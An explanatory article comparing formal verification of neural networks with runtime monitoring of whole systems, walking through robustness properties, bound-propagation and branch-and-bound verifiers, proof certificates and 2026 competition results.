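# Runtime assurance of whole systems and formal verification of neural networks: what each can scale to and what each can express

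## What are the two approaches, and why compare them?

Formal verification of neural networks and runtime assurance are two ways to obtain guarantees about a machine or program that contains a neural network. In formal verification, a program called a verifier analyses the network's internal numbers before the system enters service. It tries to prove that the network has a stated property, most often that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. In runtime assurance, a small program called a runtime monitor compares the network's inputs and outputs with written rules while the system runs. If the network breaks a rule, a simpler controller takes over or the system takes a safe action such as braking. Much of the work on both approaches concerns cars, aircraft and robots, where a wrong answer can injure people.

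### Networks, specifications and systems

A trained neural network is a mathematical function that takes a list of m numbers, such as the brightness values in a photograph, and returns a list of n numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It computes the outputs through layers of simple arithmetic. The results depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers do not choose the weights one by one, and no one can tell what the network will do by reading them.

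Neural networks vary widely in size. ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, consists of small networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another one. Each network has about 13,000 weights and takes five measurements as input. The image classifier VGGNet16 has 138 million weights and takes about 150,000 numbers as input. Both appeared in the 2026 edition of the field's annual contest for verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

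A specification is a precise statement of what a component or system must or must not do. For a neural network, it usually consists of a condition on the input and a condition that the output must then meet. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu software wrote nine such properties. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which says that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

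That property concerns the advice. Passengers care about whether the aircraft collide, which also depends on the sensors that supply the five measurements, whether the pilot follows the advice, and what the other aircraft does next. The network is one component of the system that includes all of these. A system can fail even when its network meets its specification, and it can stay safe despite the network's frequent mistakes if something else catches them. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that networks rarely run as stand-alone programs and that the larger system may have its own specification.

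### Local robustness

The property that verifiers most often try to prove goes back to a discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes to an image too small for a person to see could alter the answer of a very accurate network. Local robustness is the absence of this fault around one particular input. A network f is locally robust around an input x₀ if

for every x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

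The double bars denote distance. The perturbation radius ε limits how far the input may move, and δ limits how far the output may move in response. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses a simpler version for networks that sort inputs into classes, in which every input within ε of the original must receive the same class.

One of the competition's benchmarks uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, each taking one of 256 values. The radius is 1/255 of the range, so each number can independently go up by one step, go down by one step or stay the same. If a photograph shows a cat and the network answers "cat", local robustness at this radius means that the network still answers "cat" for every combination of these changes.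 There are up to 3 to the power 3,072 combinations, a figure with 1,466 digits, which is too many to test one at a time. A verifier therefore has to deal with the whole set at once, and this benchmark allows 100 seconds per photograph.

A proof of local robustness for one photograph of a cat does not apply to other photographs of cats. A network can also be provably robust around a photograph it misclassifies, and the two networks in the benchmark classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

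### The case for checking behaviour from outside

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) argue against relying on proofs about a network's internals. They are concerned with what they call silent failures, in which a network gives a confident wrong answer and no error message or crash alerts the rest of the system. Testing cannot rule these out because there are far too many possible inputs. Yang and Wang grant that proofs give strong guarantees before deployment, but say that proofs "struggle with scale and property expressiveness for production models". They conclude that engineers should treat the network as a black box and check its observable behaviour against a contract, a formal safety specification for the system.

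Their example is a car's pedestrian detector. The vague requirement "detect pedestrians reliably" becomes the rule that whenever the detector reports a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. A monitor for this rule needs only the reported label, the distance and the confidence. It doesn't use the detector's weights, so it would stay the same if the detector were replaced with one a thousand times larger. In a driving simulator, the method caught 29 of 31 silent failures.

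Others in the field support both parts of their complaint about proofs. On scale, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes verifying networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge. On expressiveness, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report by participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop, states that verification often cannot deal with semantic properties because they seldom have a mathematical form. For example, no formula over pixel values picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian.

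But the monitor has no such formula either. Yang and Wang's rule applies only when the network has detected a pedestrian. If the network classifies a person as a statue with high confidence, the rule isn't triggered. The workshop's participants named the lack of true answers during operation as the main limit of runtime monitoring. Yang and Wang concede that their method is only as good as its specifications, and that it may miss a failure inside the network if nothing shows at the interfaces. The black-box approach therefore avoids the problem of scale rather convincingly, but whoever writes the contract has to deal with part of the problem of expressiveness.

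### The case for proof before deployment

The motive for formal verification comes from the words "for every x" in the definition of local robustness. Those x include inputs that appear in no data set and that the network has never processed. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network therefore cannot acquire robustness from data alone, so somebody has to state the property and prove it. A monitor can report a bad answer only after the network has produced it. By then the car is already moving towards the pedestrian, and the alarm helps only if some safe action remains. Ladner and colleagues add the practical reason that safety-critical uses need formal guarantees for certification.

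The value of this advantage depends on which inputs the proof covers. For ACAS Xu, that set can be large and meaningful. Five measurements describe an encounter, and one property can cover a whole range of distances, angles and speeds, including encounters that no aircraft has yet had. Camera inputs are much harder to specify because nobody has a mathematical definition of "all the images this camera will record". Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications usually approximate this set by drawing a small region around each image in a data set. The proof then covers new images only if they are nearly identical to ones in the data set, and a new street scene will almost certainly differ too much to be covered.

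Monitoring, by contrast, can provide rigorous guarantees without exhaustive analysis in advance, according to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026). A monitor checks whatever inputs arrive, however unusual, but it needs a formal specification to check them against. Writing one remains an open problem for systems that work from learned representations of camera images.

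### Two distinctions that people run together

Yang and Wang contrast white-box proofs with black-box monitors, as does much of the debate. This contrast combines two differences, in access to the network and in timing. A white-box method uses the network's weights or internal signals, while a black-box method uses only inputs and outputs. Both kinds include methods that work before deployment and methods that work during operation.

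| | Before deployment | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | Network verifiers | Monitors of neuron activations |
| **Black-box** | Randomised smoothing | Input-output monitors |

The verifiers in the competition and Yang and Wang's contract monitor are at opposite extremes. Randomised smoothing, which the workshop's participants list among the certification methods, infers a network's robustness from its outputs on many noisy copies of an input. It doesn't use the network's weights, and its result has a small chance of being wrong.

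Monitors of neuron activations inspect the inside of a network but prove nothing about it. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed an early one in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. After training a network, they ran the training data through it again and stored the patterns of neuron activity in a compact form. In operation, the monitor compares the pattern from each new input with the stored ones. If none is similar enough, it warns that the network's decision has no support in the training data.

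*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a recent monitor of the same family. The monitor summarises the activity inside a detector that finds road users in laser scans, and uses several successive scans to estimate whether the detector has missed a road user. Its accuracy is modest. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success, was 0.704, where guessing gives 0.5. To catch 95% of the scans with a missed road user, it had to raise a false alarm on about 76% of the others.

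In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether access to a network's internals helps a monitor. They held the timing fixed and varied only the access. They built monitors for two driving networks: LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes, and VAD, which plans the car's path.

| Network | AUROC, internal signals only | AUROC, observable data only |
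|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| VAD | 0.868 | 0.924 |

For LaneSegNet, the observable data were the lanes it predicted. For VAD, they were 24 numbers describing the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. The black-box monitor did better both times, and adding the internal signals to it brought no statistically significant gain. The VAD comparison has an obvious weakness, because a "failure" meant a planned path that strayed too far from the one the car really took, and the black-box monitor received that planned path as input. Advani and colleagues therefore tried other definitions of failure, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road, and again found no clear gain from access to the internals.

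The audit covered only two networks and a few ways of summarising their signals, so its results may not hold for every monitor. Still, it suggests that access to a network's internals does not in itself make a verifier strong. A verifier needs the weights because it must establish what the network does on inputs that nobody has run, which it does by following a whole set of inputs through the layers. Querying the network on a finite number of inputs, without using the weights, leaves its behaviour on the others unknown. A monitor only has to judge one input, for which the network has already produced an output.

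Another objection to monitors that inspect a neural network's internals is that rules about neuron values are "uninformative from a system safety perspective", according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). Traditional safety monitors enforce properties that experts derive from an analysis of the whole system, which does not cover neurons.

The same system can be verified both before it runs and while it runs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm meant to grasp debris in orbit. Its engineers wrote 20 formal requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the target at the right spot. They then verified the system both statically, with the program verifier Dafny, and with monitors during test runs. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately injected. Tests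 on physical hardware also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

### Who holds which position

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is the most developed defence of guarding a neural network from outside. It contrasts two views. On the dependability view, engineers trust the learned components as little as possible and build a system that stays safe when those components fail. On the trustworthiness view, they seek assurance about the learned components themselves, through formal verification but also through training methods that aim at better behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two views and place themselves towards the dependability end.

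A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) drew the contrast more sharply in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguishing "safe use of AI" from "safe AI" and urging engineers to stop pursuing the latter. Their reason differs from Yang and Wang's. They argue that engineers can vouch for traditional software because they know exactly how it works. Nobody knows this about a neural network, so in their view it has to be treated as an untrusted black box, with external checks or guards while it runs. On this argument, faster verifiers would not be enough, because a proof of local robustness shows that a network has one property around one input without helping engineers understand how the network works.

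Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. Verifier builders would presumably answer that a proof has value even without understanding, as a load test on a bridge does, and that some guarantee about the component is better than none. Ladner and colleagues and Cordeiro and colleagues work from that premise, though the latter also want to connect proofs about networks to the specifications of the systems around them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two camps. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, they call for assurance of the whole system but object that treating its models as black boxes hides how perception, reasoning and physical behaviour relate.

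Bloomfield and Rushby raise the hardest objection to their own position. A monitor for a self-driving car must locate other vehicles and pedestrians, which is difficult without machine learning, so the monitor may also contain a neural network. They recommend designing this network differently from the one it monitors, so that the two are less likely to fail together, but someone still has to justify trusting the monitor's network more than the other.

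## How does a verifier prove that a network is locally robust?

A verifier receives a network f, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. It has to decide whether

for every x: P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

For local robustness, P requires x to be within ε of the original input, and Q requires the network's answer to stay the same. Verifiers search for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property.

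A classifier answers with the class that scores highest, so Q is a condition on the scores. If the original answer was "cat", the margin is the cat's score minus the highest of the other scores, and the answer stays "cat" as long as the margin is above zero. The verifier therefore only needs to find a positive lower bound on the margin that holds for all permitted inputs, which it can do without working out every possible output.

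*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) distinguishes three results that a verifier can return: a proof, a counterexample, or "inconclusive". A complete verifier never returns "inconclusive".

Attacking the network is a way to look for counterexamples with little computation. The attack starts near the original image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that shrinks the margin fastest, without leaving the permitted range. If it reaches an image that the network misclassifies, the network is not locally robust around the original, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the image the attack found. If the attack fails, a counterexample may still exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten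 eight. An attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found only images that the network still classified as an eight, but an exhaustive search found one that it classified as a two.

Rounding errors complicate even checking a counterexample. The field's annual contest used to accept counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one verifier's proof and another's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample overturns a claimed proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance in a reference run.

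### A network small enough to follow by hand

Most of a verifier's work goes into showing that no counterexample exists. The methods are easiest to follow on a very small network:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a function that returns a positive number unchanged and returns 0 for a negative one. Many networks apply it thousands or millions of times. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative.

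Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the verifier must prove that y is at most 1.5. This is local robustness around the input 0, with ε = 1 and δ = 1.5, because the output at 0 is 0 and the output is never negative. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. The verifier needs a procedure that also works on networks too complex for a person to understand by inspection.

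### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on every value in the network, layer by layer. In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is more than 1.5, so the result is inconclusive.

No input produces 2, because x would have to be 1 in ReLU(x) and −1 in ReLU(−x) at the same time. The intervals don't encode that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

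The arithmetic for a full layer is hardly more difficult. Many layers multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights W and add a vector b. Gowal and colleagues describe the incoming intervals by their midpoints μ and half-widths r, and compute the outgoing ones as

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. For a layer of ReLUs, they apply the ReLU to both ends of each interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

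*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method is sound. If the interval for each operation contains every value that the operation can produce from the intervals before it, then it follows, one operation at a time, that the final interval contains every output the network can produce. The final interval may also contain many values that the network can't produce, so the method isn't complete.

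The bounds are loose because the formula for r′ adds up the absolute values of the weights, so effects that would cancel in any real run accumulate instead. Each further layer can make the bounds looser. Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this looseness at the last layer by bounding the margin directly. Suppose the cat's score is h and the dog's is h − 1, with h between 0 and 1. Separate intervals for the two scores show only that the margin is at least 0, whereas subtracting the formulas first shows that it is always 1.

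### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection to x by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the straight line that meets the ReLU's graph at l and u and lies above it in between. With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives (x + 1)/2 as an upper bound for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). Adding the two gives

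y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the property holds because 1 is less than 1.5.

In a larger network, a verifier of this kind usually works backwards. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's values and replaces each ReLU with a line below or above it, depending on the sign of its weight in the sum. It continues back through the layers until only the network's inputs remain. The smallest value of the resulting expression is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression smaller. This is the core of CROWN, which several verifiers in the 2026 contest build on.

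A verifier can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1 as the lower bound on a ReLU. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two ReLUs in the example, the lower bound on y is (α₁ − α₂)x. Slopes of 1 and 0 make this bound fall to −1 at x = −1, while equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to improve the bound, much as training adjusts weights. Because every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, the adjustment can stop at any point without losing soundness.

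George and colleagues compared these methods on 30 queries about networks that read handwritten digits. Intervals proved none, CROWN proved 6 and α-CROWN proved 13, though the α-CROWN results came from an outside program whose bounds they had not yet checked. Because these methods are incomplete, they can't determine whether the other 17 queries had real counterexamples or the bounds were still too loose.

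### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the input range and bound each part separately. Suppose it splits the example at x = 0. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1. Intervals alone are now enough to prove the property, which they were not over the whole range.

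Branch and bound repeats this step as often as necessary. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled subproblems, takes one, and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the subproblem is settled. Otherwise the verifier splits it in two and puts both parts on the list. It also looks for counterexamples as it works. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property.

The split at x = 0 divides the input range and also decides whether each ReLU is active. In larger networks these are different operations. Dividing the input range can work well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, but it helps much less with images, where halving the range of one pixel value leaves thousands of others unchanged. De Palma and colleagues therefore split on ReLUs. One subproblem assumes that a chosen ReLU is active, so its output equals its input, and the other assumes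 that it is inactive, so its output is 0. In both subproblems that ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear, and a standard solver can solve it exactly. This makes branch and bound complete in principle.

The amount of computation depends on how many ReLUs are undecided, meaning that their inputs could be either positive or negative. With n undecided ReLUs, there can be up to 2ⁿ subproblems. ReLUs that the bounds have shown to be always active or always inactive do not add subproblems. A network with 100,000 ReLUs, of which 20 are undecided, therefore has at most about a million subproblems, while a network with 300 ReLUs, all undecided, could have 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits.

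The perturbation radius matters so much because a larger ε widens the range of every ReLU's input, so more of these ranges include zero and more ReLUs may need to be split. Developers put so much effort into tighter bounds because they narrow these ranges. Splitting alone would eventually give an answer, but it often takes too long. De Palma and colleagues point out that modern verifiers have to stop at a time limit, so in practice even complete verifiers can fail to give an answer.

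### Constraint solving

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead built an influential early verifier on the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. Apart from its ReLUs, a network is such a system. Reluplex delays choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as possible. If a general-purpose solver is left to try the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, the number of simplex runs can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains.

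Reluplex assigns a provisional value to every variable and then repairs violated constraints one at a time. It lets a ReLU's output temporarily disagree with its input. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the same network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), by asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1:

1. All variables start at 0, which is too low for y, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
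2. The output of ReLU(x) must rise to 0.5 to keep the sum correct.
3. The input of ReLU(x) must then rise to 0.5 as well, which makes x equal to 0.5.
4. ReLU(−x) now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so every constraint holds and the search is over.

Reluplex found this answer without splitting. In the experiments, it split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

For the property in this section, the solver would look for an x between −1 and 1 that gives a y of at least 1.5. None exists, so repairs can't succeed. Splitting on ReLU(x) settles both ReLUs. If ReLU(x) is active, x is at least 0, so the input of ReLU(−x) is at most 0 and its output must be 0. That leaves y = x, which is at most 1. If ReLU(x) is inactive, similar reasoning gives y = −x, which is again at most 1.

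The same effect made Reluplex practical on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest. With a limit of four hours for each of eight simple test problems, Reluplex solved every one within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and the four general logic solvers they tried each solved at most two. Harder problems still took a long time. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and attempts on four more networks exceeded the time limit.

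Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for simple properties. This means it belongs to a large class of search problems that no known method solves quickly in every case.

| Method | Result for the example | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | y ≤ 2, inconclusive | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds | y ≤ 1, proved | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound with intervals | y ≤ 1, proved | Yes | Yes, if it can split on every ReLU |
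| Reluplex | No x gives y ≥ 1.5, proved | Yes | Yes |

Every "yes" in the table assumes exact arithmetic. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

All of these methods take the network as they find it. Certified training instead changes the network so that a cheap method can verify it. Gowal and colleagues did this with interval bounds. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct class. They added a second loss, which they computed from worst-case scores: the lowest score that the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest that they allow for every other class. The total is

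L = κ ℓ(scores) + (1 − κ) ℓ(worst-case scores),

where ℓ is the usual loss for classifiers. At the start of training κ is 1, so only ordinary mistakes count. It gradually falls to 1/2. The radius ε starts at 0 and grows to its target, a step that Gowal and colleagues found necessary for good results.

The worst-case scores depend on the weights through the formulas for μ′ and r′, so training can shrink the intervals just as it reduces ordinary mistakes. For a digit classifier trained this way, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.3, intervals alone showed that the error rate under any permitted change was at most 8.21%. A far slower method that can search exhaustively lowered this bound only to 8.05%. Although interval propagation fails on a network with two ReLUs, it nearly matches exhaustive search on this much larger network, which was trained to suit it.

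This lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues trained the same kind of network in three ways on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The attacks used a radius of 1/255.

| Training | Error on unmodified images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% |
| Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% |
| Certified | 84.04% | 90.88% |

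Adversarial training runs attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked images correctly, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust. It lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, while certified training lowered it by 35. Any robust network should lose some accuracy, because it can't rely on details so fine that a permitted change could erase them. But adversarial training also discourages reliance on such details, so most of the extra loss probably comes from the intervals. Training with interval bounds discourages large weights even where their effects cancel. For example, it would penalise ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) as if it could reach 2, which it never does. This keeps the network from learning useful functions merely because interval arithmetic can't bound them tightly.

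The last column of the table also counts against certified training, because the adversarially trained network made fewer errors under this attack than the certified one did. That advantage isn't guaranteed to hold against a better attack, but the certified network's guarantee covered only about 6% of the images.

### How α,β-CROWN combines the methods

The winner of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, uses nearly all the techniques described so far. According to its developers, whose account Ladner and colleagues reproduce, it starts with linear bounds and optimised slopes (the α in its name). If these don't settle the query, it uses branch and bound.

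The β accounts for the conditions that splitting adds. Suppose a subproblem assumes that a ReLU is active, so its input z is at least 0. The verifier subtracts βz from the margin, with β at least 0, and computes a lower bound on the result. Under the subproblem's assumption, βz is never negative, so this is also a lower bound on the margin. The verifier then searches for the β that gives the highest bound. With this method, it doesn't have to run a linear-programming solver on every subproblem. Most of the remaining work is matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor can do for many subproblems at once.

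The verifier can also reuse results from subproblems it has already settled. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents one way to do this. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has ReLU 3 active and ReLU 7 inactive. Let s₃ and s₇ be 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. Every counterexample must then satisfy s₃ ≤ s₇. Adding this inequality, called a cutting plane, can tighten the bounds for other subproblems.

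For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can instead pass the query to a mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables that are either 0 or 1 represent the states of the ReLUs, and the ranges from α-CROWN make the problem easier to solve.

The contest also included a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, which attacks the network, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if all of these fail. Its developer entered it partly to find out which queries don't need more elaborate methods.

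### Checking a proof without trusting the verifier

A verifier is itself a large program that may contain mistakes. A team created Vibecheck, the runner-up verifier in 2026, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying the code of a mature verifier as close to infeasible. It recommends that the verifier instead produce a proof certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check.

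*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that a counterexample is its own certificate, because one can run the network on it. The claim that no counterexample exists needs more support, and *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, by Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), added certificates for this claim to Marabou, a verifier that also combines simplex with splitting. Each certificate is a tree that matches the verifier's splits, and each branch ends with a list of multipliers that turn the network's equations into a contradiction.

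In the example, write f for the output of ReLU(x) and g for the output of ReLU(−x). On the branch where ReLU(x) is active, two of the equations are

y − f − g = 0 and f − x = 0.

The certificate lists the multipliers 1 and 1, so the checker adds the equations and gets y − x − g = 0. A counterexample needs y to be at least 1.5, while x is at most 1 and g is 0 on this branch. The left side is therefore at least 0.5 and can't equal 0. On the other branch, f is 0 and g is at most 1, so y − f − g = 0 is already impossible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution.

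The checker confirms that the tree covers both cases of every split, that any tightened bound (such as g = 0 above) follows from an agreed rule, and that the multipliers produce a contradiction. This takes only multiplication, addition and comparison, with no search.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 ACAS Xu queries for which Marabou had found no counterexample. Recording the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. The check of the recorded proofs failed at 77 of the trees' more than 1.46 million branch ends. When Isac and colleagues gave these 77 cases to cvc5, a solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, it confirmed every one of Marabou's conclusions within 20 seconds. The certificates didn't cover Marabou's preprocessing of the query or several of its techniques for tightening bounds, which Isac and colleagues switched off. A certificate can also become enormous,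 since it grows with the number of splits.

The checker itself must still be trusted. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a new version of Marabou's checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker has a formal proof of its core mathematics, including its use of Farkas' lemma.

George and colleagues built a checker for the CROWN family in the proof assistant Lean. Each certificate contains the range of each ReLU's input, the bounding lines, the slopes and the assumptions from any splits. The checker repeats the calculation for each operation and rejects the certificate if the results don't match. A certificate that passes proves the property for the network as defined in Lean. Applying that result to a finished product requires a separate assumption that its graphics processor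 computes exactly the same function. George and colleagues state this assumption but do not prove it.

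## Where does verification of a network break down at production scale?

Verifiers have become far faster on the small networks researchers first built them for. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one ACAS Xu property for 41 of the 45 networks. In the 2026 contest, the verifier PyRAT proved the same property for all 45 in under three seconds each, on a machine with a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. But these are the same networks as in 2017, and results on image-processing networks are much more mixed.

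### Large networks and small regions

The verifier α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition, in 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven verifiers, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026, thirteen took part, and NeuralSAT came fourth.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries on the main track, or 94%. This figure is flattering, because 1,080 of the queries concern two small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN settled every one of those. Its results on ACAS Xu and the main image benchmarks were:

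| Benchmark | Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ranges of five measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet | Small changes to every value | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small changes to every value | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | Every value, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
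| Certified training | Every value, by 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | Every value, by 1 to 15 brightness steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGGNet16, with 138 million weights, is by far the largest network in the table, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of these queries allow only one pixel to change. Because VGGNet16 uses small filters, that pixel affects only a few ReLUs in the early layers and the rest keep their exact values, so the verifier has few undecided ReLUs to split. Other queries let all 150,528 input values change, although Ladner and colleagues don't state by how much. Fifteen of the proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds. The other three took about 18 minutes each, and every other verifier failed on at least two of those three.

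A guarantee that covers changes to only one pixel also has limited use. It doesn't cover changes to two pixels or a slightly darker image, in which nearly every pixel changes.

MetaRoom uses a more realistic kind of change. It tests whether a network that recognises indoor objects keeps its answer when the camera moves or turns. The movements are about 0.01 millimetres and the turns about 0.00025 degrees, which is negligible for a robot driving through a room. The benchmark's designers recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the query lets all pixels vary independently between those limits. The query therefore includes many images that no camera position would produce, and the six counterexamples may be among them.

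The two vision transformers have two and three layers, while the smallest model in the original paper on vision transformers has twelve. The designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of 200 photographs. The designers had already removed photographs on which an attack succeeded and those that a simple verifier could easily prove robust, so the 200 weren't typical.

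Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 in about a second each and received full points. I would be wary of choosing a verifier based on that result.

ACT's proofs may be right, but 123 is the safer figure. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a verifier that always answered "robust" would have scored just as well, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks.

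The traffic-sign networks are binary, with nearly all weights set to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. One of them classifies 96% of German test signs correctly. No verifier proved robustness for any of the 45 queries, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Verification succeeded in those 36 cases, because it correctly showed that the networks aren't robust.

Each image query covers a small region around one recorded image. Strict global robustness would instead require every pair of nearby inputs to receive the same class. No useful classifier can meet this requirement, because two inputs on opposite sides of the border between "cat" and "dog" can be arbitrarily close together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires two nearby inputs to receive the same class only if the network is confident about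 both.

A verifier for this property has to follow two runs of the network at once. The best previous verifier could handle 15 ReLUs. The new one handles 500 in a single layer, or six layers of 50, while tools for local robustness handle thousands. Athavale and colleagues tested it on networks in use, including one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities on wearable devices. Some production networks are small enough to verify for a much stronger property than local robustness, but networks that process street scenes are too large.

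### How much a perfect verifier would add

Certified accuracy avoids hand-picked queries because it counts every test image. For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with recent certified-training methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and network | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
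| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

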